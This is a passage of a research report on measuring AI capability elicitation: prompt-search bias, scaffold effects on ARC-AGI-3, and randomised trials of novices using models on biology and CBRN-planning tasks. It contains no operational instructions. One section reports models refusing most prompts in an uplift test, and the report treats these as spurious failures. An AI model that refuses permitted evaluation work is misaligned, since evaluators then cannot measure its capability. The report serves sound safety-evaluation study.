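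The tests of SIREN used eleven small open models and the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. Prompts were tuned automatically, either by random search or with DSPy, a software library for optimising prompts. Each method was run with budgets of 500,000, 1.5 million, 3 million and 6.5 million tokens. On mathematics with random search, the winning prompt's score averaged 3.06 points above the reference value, while SIREN's estimate averaged 0.01 points below it. Relying on the winning prompt's score also led to the wrong conclusion about whether tuning had beaten the default prompt in 23 of 44 cases, compared with 2 for SIREN.

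These figures make the winner's curse look worse than it was. The reference value uses SIREN's weighting rule, which gives the prompts nearly equal weights with the settings in these experiments. A prompt that scores 40 per cent gets a weight of 0.525, and one that scores 30 per cent gets 0.475. SIREN therefore estimates roughly how well a random prompt from the shortlist would perform, whereas most people would deploy the top one. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with fresh data for its own deployment rule, the average error was 0.22 points for the winner's score and 0.24 for SIREN. Both were right about tuning in 165 of 176 cases. Luck could have little effect because the shortlists had only 6 or 10 prompts and the pools had more than 1,100 shared questions, none of which had been used in the search.

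The choice of rule can still change a decision. The model Yi-1.5 scored 19.6 per cent on mathematics with its default prompt. After a DSPy search that used 1.5 million tokens, the top prompt scored 21.4 per cent, but the reference value was 19.3. Tuning probably helped someone who deployed the top prompt and slightly hurt someone who picked from the shortlist almost at random.

SIREN's mathematical guarantees require the questions to be independent samples of the tasks that matter, and there must be many of them compared with the fixed number of models, budgets, splits and shortlisted prompts. The weights must also change smoothly with the scores, which rules out simply taking the top prompt. In simulations with near ties, nominal 95 per cent intervals for that simpler rule contained the true value as little as 89.8 per cent of the time, compared with 93.7 to 96.0 per cent for smooth weights.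 The guarantees take the finished search as given and don't cover how much the result would vary if someone searched again, so SIREN estimates something narrower than θ(B). Zhang and colleagues leave fully open-ended search to future work, such as when an engineer reads the failures, has an idea and rewrites the prompt.

### One model and two scaffolds

Scaffolds can change scores far more than the wording of a prompt can. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, consists of simple grid-based games with no stated rules or goals. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people playing for the first time. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent in the standard one.

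ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September about the previous version of Astra, explains the two setups. In the *Standard harness*, every company's model gets the same minimal interface and can carry forward only the visible notes it writes. The *Provider Adapter harness* uses the model developer's own features for managing long conversations. For Astra, these features preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarise conversations that grow too long. Neither harness supplies rules or strategies for the games.

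ARC Prize reports both because the standard harness compares models under identical conditions, while the adapter measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer intended. The foundation thinks a truly general AI should succeed with the standard harness. The foundation's table for the September model covers six levels of reasoning effort, four of which appear here.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
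|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The adapter runs cost less at every level, so the gain didn't come from more spending on computing. The adapter added 36 points at maximum effort and about 80 at low effort, so no single figure describes its contribution. The widely quoted scores of 62.7 and 99.9 per cent are the best of six results in each column, which is a mild form of selection. ARC Prize also bases each result on a single run, so the order of the adapter scores deserves little weight.

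Comparisons over time are easy to get wrong when the harness changes. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78 per cent in July and GPT-6 at 99.95 per cent in September, without naming the harness. The earlier score came from the standard harness and the later one from the adapter. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, still a very large improvement.

### Whether the scaffold belongs to the system

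OpenAI had argued for counting such features before it released GPT-6. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens.

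OpenAI trains its models to work with these two settings and uses them in its own products, so a test without them measures a configuration that few customers would choose. This argument is sound for anyone asking what the model can do in practice, though OpenAI has an interest in the higher score. A safety team should accept it too, because an attacker can turn on the same settings. According to the news site The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that standard settings without provider-specific features make comparisons fair.

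Identical conditions can still handicap some models more than others. On the standard harness, Faisal puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first with 81.2 per cent, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3. ARC Prize lists Astra at 100 and Fable 5.2 at 97.72. These scores are unlabelled, but those for Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon match their adapter results, so Fable's is probably an adapter score too. If so, the two leading models swap places when the harness changes.

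The case against counting a scaffold is much stronger when its builders know the test. The Decoder reports that, in one experiment with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 used a hand-crafted harness and scored 97.1 per cent on a game the harness's builders knew, but 0 on an unfamiliar one. The builders had evidently put their own understanding of the first game into the software. Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, wants evaluators to discount this kind of developer knowledge. According to the website Noqta, he would allow general settings that every customer can use and forbid harnesses custom-made for the benchmark.

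Some harnesses fall between his two categories. Schema, which Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, has a model write a program of how each game works, test it against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. This gives the model a procedure suited to games of this kind, but not the rules of any particular game. Using Schema, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together scored about 99 per cent on the public games, which anyone can study in advance. Opus 4.8 played first, Fable 5 replayed every game that scored below 80, and the builders kept the higher score. The result therefore depends on both models, the procedure and the rule for choosing between scores. Strands Agents similarly reports 99.95 per cent for Claude Opus 5 in its own general toolkit, against an official score of 30.16.

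Testing on tasks that the developers have never seen, as Chollet advises, would settle most of these cases. If the score holds up, an evaluator can report it as the result of the model with the scaffold, but she should also report the score with a minimal scaffold. A model that needs its users to supply an elaborate procedure is less capable by itself than one that invents the procedure, even if both score 99 per cent. ARC Prize takes a similar view of a test in which Astra could write and run its own code. Because the human players had no such tools, the foundation treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

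### The claim of five to twenty times

The AI Security Institute says that elicitation can be worth five to twenty times more training compute, but it does not name the research behind this claim. The figures match those in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), which reviews five types of technique: tools, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among solutions, and generating data for further training. For each technique, the paper estimates the *compute-equivalent gain*, which is the increase in training compute that would have improved the score by the same amount.

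Davidson and colleagues found that most of the techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase and some were worth more than twentyfold. Summarizing the gains as "between five and twenty" leaves out the techniques that gained more than twentyfold and those that gained less than fivefold. Davidson and colleagues call their work non-experimental. They drew on published results for different techniques on different tasks, and did not run one model with and without each technique.

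The conversion depends on the test, because a given gain is equivalent to more training on a test where training helps less. Suppose a better prompt adds 7 points. If ten times more training would add 10 points on that test, the prompt is equivalent to 10^(7/10), or about five, times the training. On a test where ten times more training adds only 5.4 points, the same 7 points are equivalent to 10^(7/5.4), or about twenty, times the training, which makes the prompt look four times as valuable.

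Evidence from 2026 supports the claim that work after training can matter a lot, but it doesn't confirm the range. Changing two settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. But METR found that the developers' own coding products gave two 2025 models little or no advantage over its general scaffolds. Neither result includes an estimate of how much additional training would have had the same effect. The baseline has also changed, because developers now train models to reason at length and use tools, abilities that evaluators in 2023 often had to add. An evaluator should not multiply anything by five or twenty to correct for weak elicitation. If she needs a figure for her own test, she can estimate the effect of tuning as she would that of a hint, by comparing the results with those of larger models from the same family.

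### A ledger of effort

Readers could judge a searched score much better if evaluators published the elicitation budget with it. The International Network already asks for discarded settings and full logs. A ledger would also record the effort and expertise behind them. The table shows an invented ledger for the test with twenty planted faults, where the engineer developed her prompts and scaffold on 60 practice faults.

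| Entry | What to record | Warehouse test |
|---|---|---|
| Person-hours | Time spent writing prompts, building scaffolds and reading transcripts | 45 hours |
| Prompts and scaffolds tried | Every version, including the discarded ones | 20 prompts, 3 scaffolds |
| Runs | Every attempt, with development separate from the reported score | 1,380 in development, 20 reported |
| Compute | Cost or tokens, divided in the same way | $8,280 in development, $120 reported |
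| Test items seen | Items whose results or contents influenced any choice | None of the 20 test faults |
| Elicitor's expertise | Knowledge of the field, of the model and of the test | Experienced programmer, new to this model, did not know the test faults |

Different readers need different entries. A statistician checking for the winner's curse needs the number of versions tried and the test items seen. If the engineer had looked at even a few of the 20 test faults while choosing a prompt, the reported score would no longer come entirely from unseen faults. The warehouse manager needs the entries for person-hours and expertise to judge whether his own staff could get the same result. A safety team would compare those entries with the skills and resources of a likely attacker.

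Expertise is the hardest entry to fill in fairly. An hour from someone who has used a model daily for a year may achieve more than a week from a newcomer, and no unit accounts for that difference. A short description of the elicitor's experience is still better than a job title, and it should mention whether they had worked on the model, the scaffold or the test before.

The ledger also understates the effort when the engineer borrows work. If she downloads a scaffold that another team spent a year improving, her own 45 hours leave out most of the effort. She should name the scaffold's source and the tasks its builders tuned it on. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that scored 75.56 per cent on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard with an open model on a single graphics card. The entry combined agents that keep files of confirmed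 and rejected rules, a compressed model, faster software and further training on recorded sessions. Frieder credits the result to many such choices together, so readers would learn almost nothing about the entry from a report that just called it a "scaffold".

A ledger should also record actual spending. ARC Prize has a policy of capping each run at $10,000, but its published costs for the September model range from $17,332 to $49,791.

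### When two models swap places

In an invented comparison, evaluators tune two models for different lengths of time and test each version once on fresh items.

| Hours of tuning | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 48% |
| 5 | 60% | 57% |
| 20 | 62% | 66% |
| 80 | 63% | 69% |

Suppose model A's developer spends 20 hours tuning prompts and scaffolds for its own model but runs model B without tuning. Model A scores 62 and model B scores 48, so the developer reports a 14-point lead. With 20 hours of tuning for each, model B leads by four points. The difference in tuning time alone reverses the ranking, without anyone falsifying a score or looking at the test items.

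Equal budgets don't produce a single correct ranking either, because model A leads at 5 hours and model B at 20. The ranking also reverses in Zhang and colleagues' data. With default prompts on the mathematics questions, GLM-4 scored 25.5 per cent and Qwen2.5-3B scored 24.9. With the largest DSPy budget, Qwen2.5-3B rose to 30.2, while the reference value for GLM-4 was still 25.5.

Evaluators should therefore choose several budgets before the search begins and publish the score at each. If they choose a budget after seeing the results, they can pick the one where their favourite model wins, which is the same problem as with the 20 prompts. A manager with an afternoon to set up the model should buy model A. A safety team worried about persistent attackers should look at the 80-hour row. Model B gained three points between 20 and 80 hours, so the team can't assume that its score has levelled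 off by 80 hours.

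## Randomised trials of people working with a model

If the warehouse manager wants a model for his engineers to use rather than one that works unsupervised, he needs to know how many more faults they would repair with it than without it. Researchers usually answer such questions with a two-arm randomised trial. They randomly assign people to a group that gets the model or a control group that doesn't, give both groups the same tasks and compare the results.

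### What a two-arm trial estimates

Every participant has two possible results, one with the model and one without, and researchers can observe only one of them. Because chance decides who gets the model, the two groups are alike on average. The difference between their mean results therefore estimates the average effect of access:

uplift = average over participants of (result with access − result without access)

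The figure holds for these participants, tasks and control condition. It measures the effect of having access to the model, so the group with access includes participants who never open it.

Suppose 80 engineers take part in a trial with the twenty planted faults, and the average uplift is five faults. The model may be easy to use, so that every engineer gains five. Or half the engineers may question it well and gain ten, while the other half accept its first theory and gain nothing. In the second case, the manager should train his staff, and a safety team should plan for a gain of ten, because a determined attacker will learn to question the model well.

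The trial can't distinguish these cases because each engineer is observed in only one group. Greater variation in results among the engineers with the model would suggest the second case, but it wouldn't show that skill in questioning the model was the reason. A strong model with unskilled users can also produce the same uplift as a weaker model with skilled users.

### The Active Site trial

The largest public trial of novices doing laboratory work with language models ran from June to August 2025 at Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models help beginners with the kind of work needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques.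 The trial used a virus that does not cause disease.

All the participants took a four-hour course on using language models before the researchers assigned them to groups. It covered prompting, uploading images and dealing with invented answers, but used no examples from the study's tasks. Since both groups took the course, it can't explain a difference between them. By contrast, the participants who got an AI assistant in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) also did a tutorial on using it, so that experiment measures the combined effect of the assistant and the tutorial.

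An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to the model group and 76 to the control group, separately for the morning and afternoon sessions. The control group could search the web, watch videos and read forums, but could not post questions or use AI. The model group had the same resources and could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

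The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their instructions stated only the goal of each task. Nobody taught them the techniques or gave them a protocol, and they had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

The participants knew which group they were in, but the people marking their work did not. Each participant submitted samples under a secret code. Two coordinators, who had no part in the marking, collected the samples and mixed the two groups' work before assessment.

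The main outcome was completing all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Hardly anyone did so.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | One-sided P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
| Cell culture, all participants | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 0.059 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 0.025 |

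The model group did better at cell culture and succeeded about six days sooner. The last row makes this look more certain than it is because it leaves out people who dropped out or missed sessions, and having a model may have influenced who stayed.

The success rates on the core tasks, 5.2 against 6.6 per cent, are weak evidence either way about whether the models helped. The researchers had planned for rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. Because the actual rates were so low, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

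Hong and colleagues later combined all five of the trial's tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Access may therefore have lowered the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it, although the statistical model gives an 85.5 per cent probability that it raised the rate. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

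The benefit of model access was most consistent in the intermediate steps. The researchers split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on all of them except the final step of DNA assembly. They estimated an 81 to 96 per cent probability, depending on the task, that access helped people get further. Counting steps can detect modest help that a pass-or-fail result misses, but someone who gets further may still be unable to finish the task.

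Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected the models to help more, predicting that 27 per cent of the model group and 12 per cent of the control group would complete the core tasks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, their forecasts of biological risk moved closer together once they knew the trial's results and one another's forecasts.

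### Weak answers or weak questions

The models outperformed many biologists on written tests, but their effect in the laboratory was small. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, wrote for METR (2026) that trials like this measure a model's maximum capability together with the participants' ability to use it. Either could have limited the effect in the laboratory.

Participants had little trouble getting step-by-step instructions for growing cells. For DNA assembly, they needed the models to analyse genetic sequences and recommend particular fragments and chemicals, and the models often got these wrong. The model group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the control group, but requested the correct materials at about the same rate.

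Hong and colleagues partly attribute this to difficulty in eliciting accurate answers. That is plausible, but the models of mid-2025 might have given wrong sequences to anyone. A skilled elicitor who had not seen the correct answers could test this by putting the same problems to the same models. If she got the right sequences, the novices had failed to elicit an ability the models had. If she didn't, better questions would probably not have helped the novices.

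Other signs also suggest that participants used the models poorly. Forty per cent of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph may help a model diagnose a failing experiment. Total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. Between the second and eighth weeks, the model group lost confidence that the models were helping, while the control group became more convinced that models would have helped them.

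People who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, the only task with enough successes to check. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple link between more use and better results, and suggest that using the models well takes more skill than a four-hour course provides. But participants chose how much to use the models, and those who got stuck probably asked more questions, which could hide a real benefit. The estimate is also imprecise. Heavier use was associated with 39 per cent higher odds of success, with a confidence interval from 29 per cent lower to 173 per cent higher.

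Recruiting more people to use the model doesn't solve this problem. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) put more students in the GPT group than in the control group, in order to study how differently they used it. This gave more conversations to compare, but the students still chose their own ways of working, so a link between good questions and good exam results may only mean that able students ask better questions and also do better in exams.

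### Newer models and newer trials

The Active Site participants mostly used models from the Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI o3 generation, and GPT-5 became available on 7 August. Developers have since replaced these models several times, so the trial is a 2025 baseline, not an estimate of what novices can do now. Righetti notes that four leading models came out during the trial. He suggests running such trials about twice a year to check whether the faster written tests still predict anything useful. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, but he considers the need for skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money.

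The setting also matters, because a model can do much of a computer-based task itself but can't handle laboratory equipment. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a 2026 study with eight sets of biology tasks done entirely on a computer. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger planning study by Amazon, in which 527 non-experts planned simulated chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group used only the internet, and another had an unreleased model from the start. A third planned with the internet on the first day and revised the plan with the model on the second. The researchers tried to give each group the same mix of prior experience with language models,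 and experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons, amounted to at least a tenth of the marking scale, and appeared both in plans written from scratch and in revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and the model stayed below the threshold when the researchers retested it.

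The comparison of plans written from scratch is more convincing. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so the second day's gains include whatever people would have gained from another day's work. Requiring uplift in both comparisons also makes a dangerous result easier to miss, since a model could help a great deal with new plans but little with revisions. An even mix of experience stops one group from having an advantage, but it doesn't show whether practised users gained more than beginners.

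Anthropic has run smaller trials with experts and reported them in system cards, the documents that developers publish about a new model and its tests. The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which biologists with doctorates had 16 hours to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical mistakes, any of which would ruin the procedure.

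| Model | Participants | Average critical mistakes, of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, in an earlier trial | 10 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a control group of six who had only the internet, but none of them wrote a complete protocol. Opus 4.5's users made fewer mistakes than its successor's users. They may have benefited from spreading the work over four days instead of three, and in a group of ten, two or three people skilled at getting help from a model could move the average noticeably. Like some other trials, this one also scored the model alone, which helps show whether the biologists added anything.

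In September 2026, the card for Claude Mythos 5.1 described an exercise in which five teams used the model to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Anthropic paired each biologist with a dedicated expert in language models, so the teams didn't have to rely on the biologists' own skill with the model. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart.

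The results suggest that a generalist with a good model and a skilled elicitor can come close to a specialist with the same help. But every team had both the model and the elicitor, so the exercise can't show what either contributed. Anthropic adds, from its wider testing of the same model, that users who know how to challenge the model's recommendations catch more of its errors, while others carry the errors forward.

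### An early trial of experts and students

In January 2024, OpenAI made an early attempt to study differences between users in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students with some training in biology. It randomly assigned the members of each group to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4, and compared the two groups' gains on ten-point scales.

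| Participants | Gain in accuracy with GPT-4 | Gain in completeness with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Students | 0.25 | 0.41 |

None of the gains was statistically significant, and GPT-4 is long out of date. Measuring experts and students separately is still instructive, because a single average for all 100 people would have hidden the 0.63-point gap between the two groups' gains in accuracy.

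If the gap was real, a likely reason is that the experts could ask more precise questions and judge the answers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* gives this reason for expecting people with some training to gain more than novices. But OpenAI could randomise only access to the model, not expertise, and the experts differed from the students in age, laboratory experience and perhaps motivation. Expertise in biology also doesn't imply skill with a model, and a student who uses one every day may be better at it than an experienced virologist who never has.

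### What people who run these trials find difficult

Much of the practical knowledge about such trials never reaches published papers. Paskov and colleagues conducted their 16 interviews in July and August 2025 and published the results in March 2026. The interviewees had worked on 16 studies with a median of 110 participants, and did not expect three of the studies to become public. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so developers' difficulties are probably underrepresented.

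Differences in **AI literacy**, or skill in using AI, can distort a trial. If the participants are less skilled than the people a decision concerns, the trial will underestimate the uplift for those people. If one group happens to be more skilled than the other, the comparison between them is biased. The interviewees suggested testing participants' AI skills when recruiting them, balancing the groups by experience, giving everyone an introductory course, or adjusting the analysis for skill.

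These remedies have different limits. Balancing the groups fixes the second problem but not the first. Recruiting only skilled users gives an estimate that applies only to them. A short course makes beginners more alike, but researchers still won't know what six months of practice would do.

**Control conditions** get harder to define as AI spreads into ordinary software. The interviewees wanted researchers to name the tool that the model replaces and to agree on standard sets of control tools. Control participants can also easily cheat by using AI. Proposed remedies include restricted laptops, monitoring, and an amnesty after the study for people who admit to it. Active Site blocked AI tools on its devices and network, but 4 of the 76 control participants still reported in the exit survey that they had occasionally used AI to help with the study. Excluding them didn't change the conclusions.

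When a trial is meant to inform a decision about releasing a model, the previous model may be a better control than the internet, because people can already use that model. But if every trial compares a model only with its latest predecessor, each may find a small gain even as the gains add up to a large one. Anthropic's virology trial partly avoids this problem by comparing Mythos Preview with the internet as well as with its predecessors.

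**Expectancy effects** arise because participants know whether they have a model. Participants who expect it to be brilliant may persist longer, while others may stop asking because they expect nonsense. Researchers can hide group assignments from the people who mark and analyse the results, as Active Site did, but this doesn't change how the participants behave. A researcher trying to isolate the model's ability would want to remove the effect of expectations, but the warehouse manager may want to include it because his engineers will have expectations too.

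**Model updates** can change the treatment halfway through a study. One interviewee's team noticed that a model refused more requests after an update, and could no longer get the earlier version. If everyone in the model group gets an update on the same day, the comparison with the control group is still fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product. If some people get the update earlier than others, participants in the same group receive different treatments. The interviewees wanted developers to guarantee fixed versions for the length of a study. A fixed version is better for a claim about one model. Active Site instead gave its whole model group each new release, which is closer to how people use these products.

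**Missing documentation** makes the results hard to use. One interviewee complained that readers of a developer's model documentation often can't tell whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they sat a multiple-choice exam or planned something at length. General reporting standards already ask for much of this information, but an uplift trial should also state how much practice its participants had with language models, because readers can't otherwise apply the result to other users. The interviewees suggested giving vetted readers more of the dangerous or confidential details and having an advisory board review what to publish.

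### Randomising training as well as access

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend that researchers deliberately vary how familiar participants are with a model and how much training they get. A *factorial design* does this by randomising two things at once. Researchers randomly assign each engineer to work with or without the model and, separately, to take either a course in eliciting good work from it or an equally long course on an unrelated subject. The unrelated course ensures that the extra attention doesn't favour one group. The scores below are invented.

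| Course | Faults repaired without the model, of 20 | Faults repaired with the model, of 20 | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated subject | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Elicitation | 9 | 16 | 7 |

The elicitation course helps a little even without the model, perhaps because it teaches people to describe a problem clearly. But it also raises the uplift from three faults to seven. The difference, four faults, is the *interaction*. In the usual equation, it is the last coefficient:

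faults repaired = a + b × access + c × training + d × access × training

In this example, engineers score an average of 8 with neither access to the model nor a training course, 9 with the course alone, 11 with access alone and 16 with both. Access therefore adds 3 points for untrained engineers and 7 for trained ones. A two-arm trial of access with equal numbers of trained and untrained engineers would measure an average uplift of 5, but would not show that the course increases the uplift.

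A large positive interaction shows that untrained users were leaving some of the model's help unused, so a trial of beginners would understate what practised users could do with it. Researchers can't divide the credit for the extra four faults between the model and the training, because finding them required both. An interaction near zero is harder to interpret, because the model may be so easy to use that training adds nothing, it may have no further ability to draw out, or the course may have been bad. Researchers can check the course by testing participants' elicitation skill on unrelated tasks afterwards.

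Someone who has not seen the planted faults should write the course, as with standing advice in a prompt. Otherwise the course may contain hints about the faults, and c and d will include the effect of those hints.

Researchers also need to decide in advance whether to express uplift as a ratio or a difference, because the choice can make an interaction appear or disappear. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a ratio, dividing people's performance with the model by their performance without it. Suppose access raises the success rate from 5 to 10 per cent for untrained people and from 20 to 40 per cent for trained people. Both ratios are 2, so there is no interaction on that scale, but the trained group gains 20 percentage points and the untrained group gains 5. The difference in points is usually more useful for safety because it shows how many more people succeed.

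The ratio becomes infinite when nobody in the control group succeeds. Vaccaro and colleagues would treat this as a warning that the model makes a previously impossible task possible. But in a small trial, everyone in the control group can easily fail by chance. If the true success rate without a model is 6.6 per cent, as in Active Site's control group, a group of ten working without a model has about an even chance of having no successes.

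The main drawback of the factorial design is that it needs many people. Suppose N participants' results each have variance σ². With two equal groups, the estimated effect of access has variance 4σ²/N. An estimate of the interaction compares four groups of N/4 people, so its variance is 16σ²/N. Estimating the interaction as precisely as the effect of access therefore takes four times as many people. If the interaction is half as large as that effect, detecting it takes sixteen times as many.

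Hong and colleagues calculated that they needed about 150 people for a 90 per cent chance of detecting an increase of 21.6 percentage points. The other rows below scale up from that figure, assuming roughly equal variance in every group.

| Comparison | Effect to detect | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Access against no access, two groups | 21.6 points | 150 |
| Interaction, four groups | 21.6 points | 600 |
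| Interaction, four groups | 10.8 points | 2,400 |
| Training among people with the model, three groups | 21.6 points | 225 |

The three-group design leaves out people who take the elicitation course but don't get the model. Omitting this group saves a lot of effort if the course is useless without a model. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) comes close to this design. It randomly assigned people to study with ChatGPT or without any language model, then randomly gave the novices in the ChatGPT group one of four kinds of learning support. The researchers can compare the kinds of support among ChatGPT users, but they can't tell whether the same support would have helped people with textbooks just as much.

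Few research groups could put 2,400 people through eight weeks in a laboratory. Only three of the studies in the interviews had more than 1,000 participants. Shorter tasks on a computer are more practical, especially if each person does several and earns marks for partial progress, because this reduces the variance in people's results. But Vaccaro and colleagues want safety trials to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter, since missing a dangerous effect is worse than a false alarm. That increases the participant numbers in the table by about a quarter.

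They also want researchers who find no significant effect to run an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter. The same standard should apply to claims about skill. Active Site did not find that prior experience with language models significantly changed the benefit of having one (P = 0.12), but with 153 people it could have missed a substantial difference.

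## Comparing the person, the model and the two together

A trial comparing people with and without a model can show a large uplift even if the people are holding the model back, so some researchers also test the model alone. This extra condition needs no participants and is usually cheap.

### Novices on eight sets of biology tasks

In February 2026, the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio published a trial that included this condition. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested whether models help people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. The tasks were all done on a computer and included finding what had gone wrong in a virology procedure.

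Ten people, most with backgrounds such as English, film or psychology, answered six sets of written questions over two months. From one task to the next, they switched between working with only the internet and working with access to models. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program in Python, worked on two sets of coding tasks. Each typically did one task under one condition. The longest task had a 13-hour limit. People with access to models could consult several, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

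In this trial, the novices' accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, roughly a 3.5-fold gain. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites the trial for a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy, but 4.16 (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio, which compares the ratios of right to wrong answers.

On four of the tests, the assisted novices and the models alone scored as follows.

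| Test | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 10.7% (average), 21.1% (best) |

The models did far better alone on the first two tests, where the figures appear to come from the best model. That comparison is a little unfair to the novices, who had to choose between models without the answer key that researchers used to identify the best one. About half of the participants with access expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. The average model's score is a better guide to what a novice would have scored by picking one model and copying its answers.

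Zhang and colleagues conclude that the novices did not get the best help the models could give. Most of them (83 per cent) tried to verify the models' answers, but those who deferred to the models more tended to score higher. This makes sense if novices can't tell a good virology answer from a bad one, since checking then mostly gives them chances to discard good answers.

On three of the four tests with expert scores, the assisted novices also beat experts who had only the internet. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, they scored 27.7 per cent against the experts' 22.2, while novices without models scored 5.1. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had up to 90, so some of that lead may come from the extra time.

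### What else differed between the conditions

A model-alone score is a fair comparison only if the model works on the same task, with the same materials and marking. The Long-Form Virology task didn't meet these conditions. All the participants received the published paper that describes the central method and had two hours to study it, while the models tested alone had to find suitable literature themselves, which they did using web access. But two of the four models refused most or all of the prompts, and the researchers scored every refusal as zero. The participants' instructions also left out a required section, so graders marked the last part of their work on seven criteria and the models' on ten.

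The assisted novices beat the average model on this task, but this is weak evidence that people added anything, because the paper gave the novices a head start and refusals lowered the models' average. METR would count these refusals as spurious failures. Scoring a refusal as zero fairly reflects what an ordinary customer would get, but a safety team would want the score with the refusals removed.

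The paper also affected the comparison between the two groups of novices. Those with models scored 53.4 per cent and those without scored 58.2, a difference that chance could explain. This was the only one of the eight sets where access to models didn't help. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models had less to contribute because the novices were given the paper to read and didn't have to search the literature for it.

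The assisted novices beat even the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many subjects. This result looks like the best case for human involvement, but it is weak evidence because there were only 18 questions. A score of 27.8 per cent is five right answers, so the novices led by about one question. The researchers also stopped collecting data for that test early, because a few participants had found some of the exam's questions posted in full online.

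The results on all six written tests also depend on the same ten people, some of whom may have been unusually good or bad at using models. Asking them more questions measures those ten more precisely but reveals little about anyone else.

### Members of the public asking for medical advice

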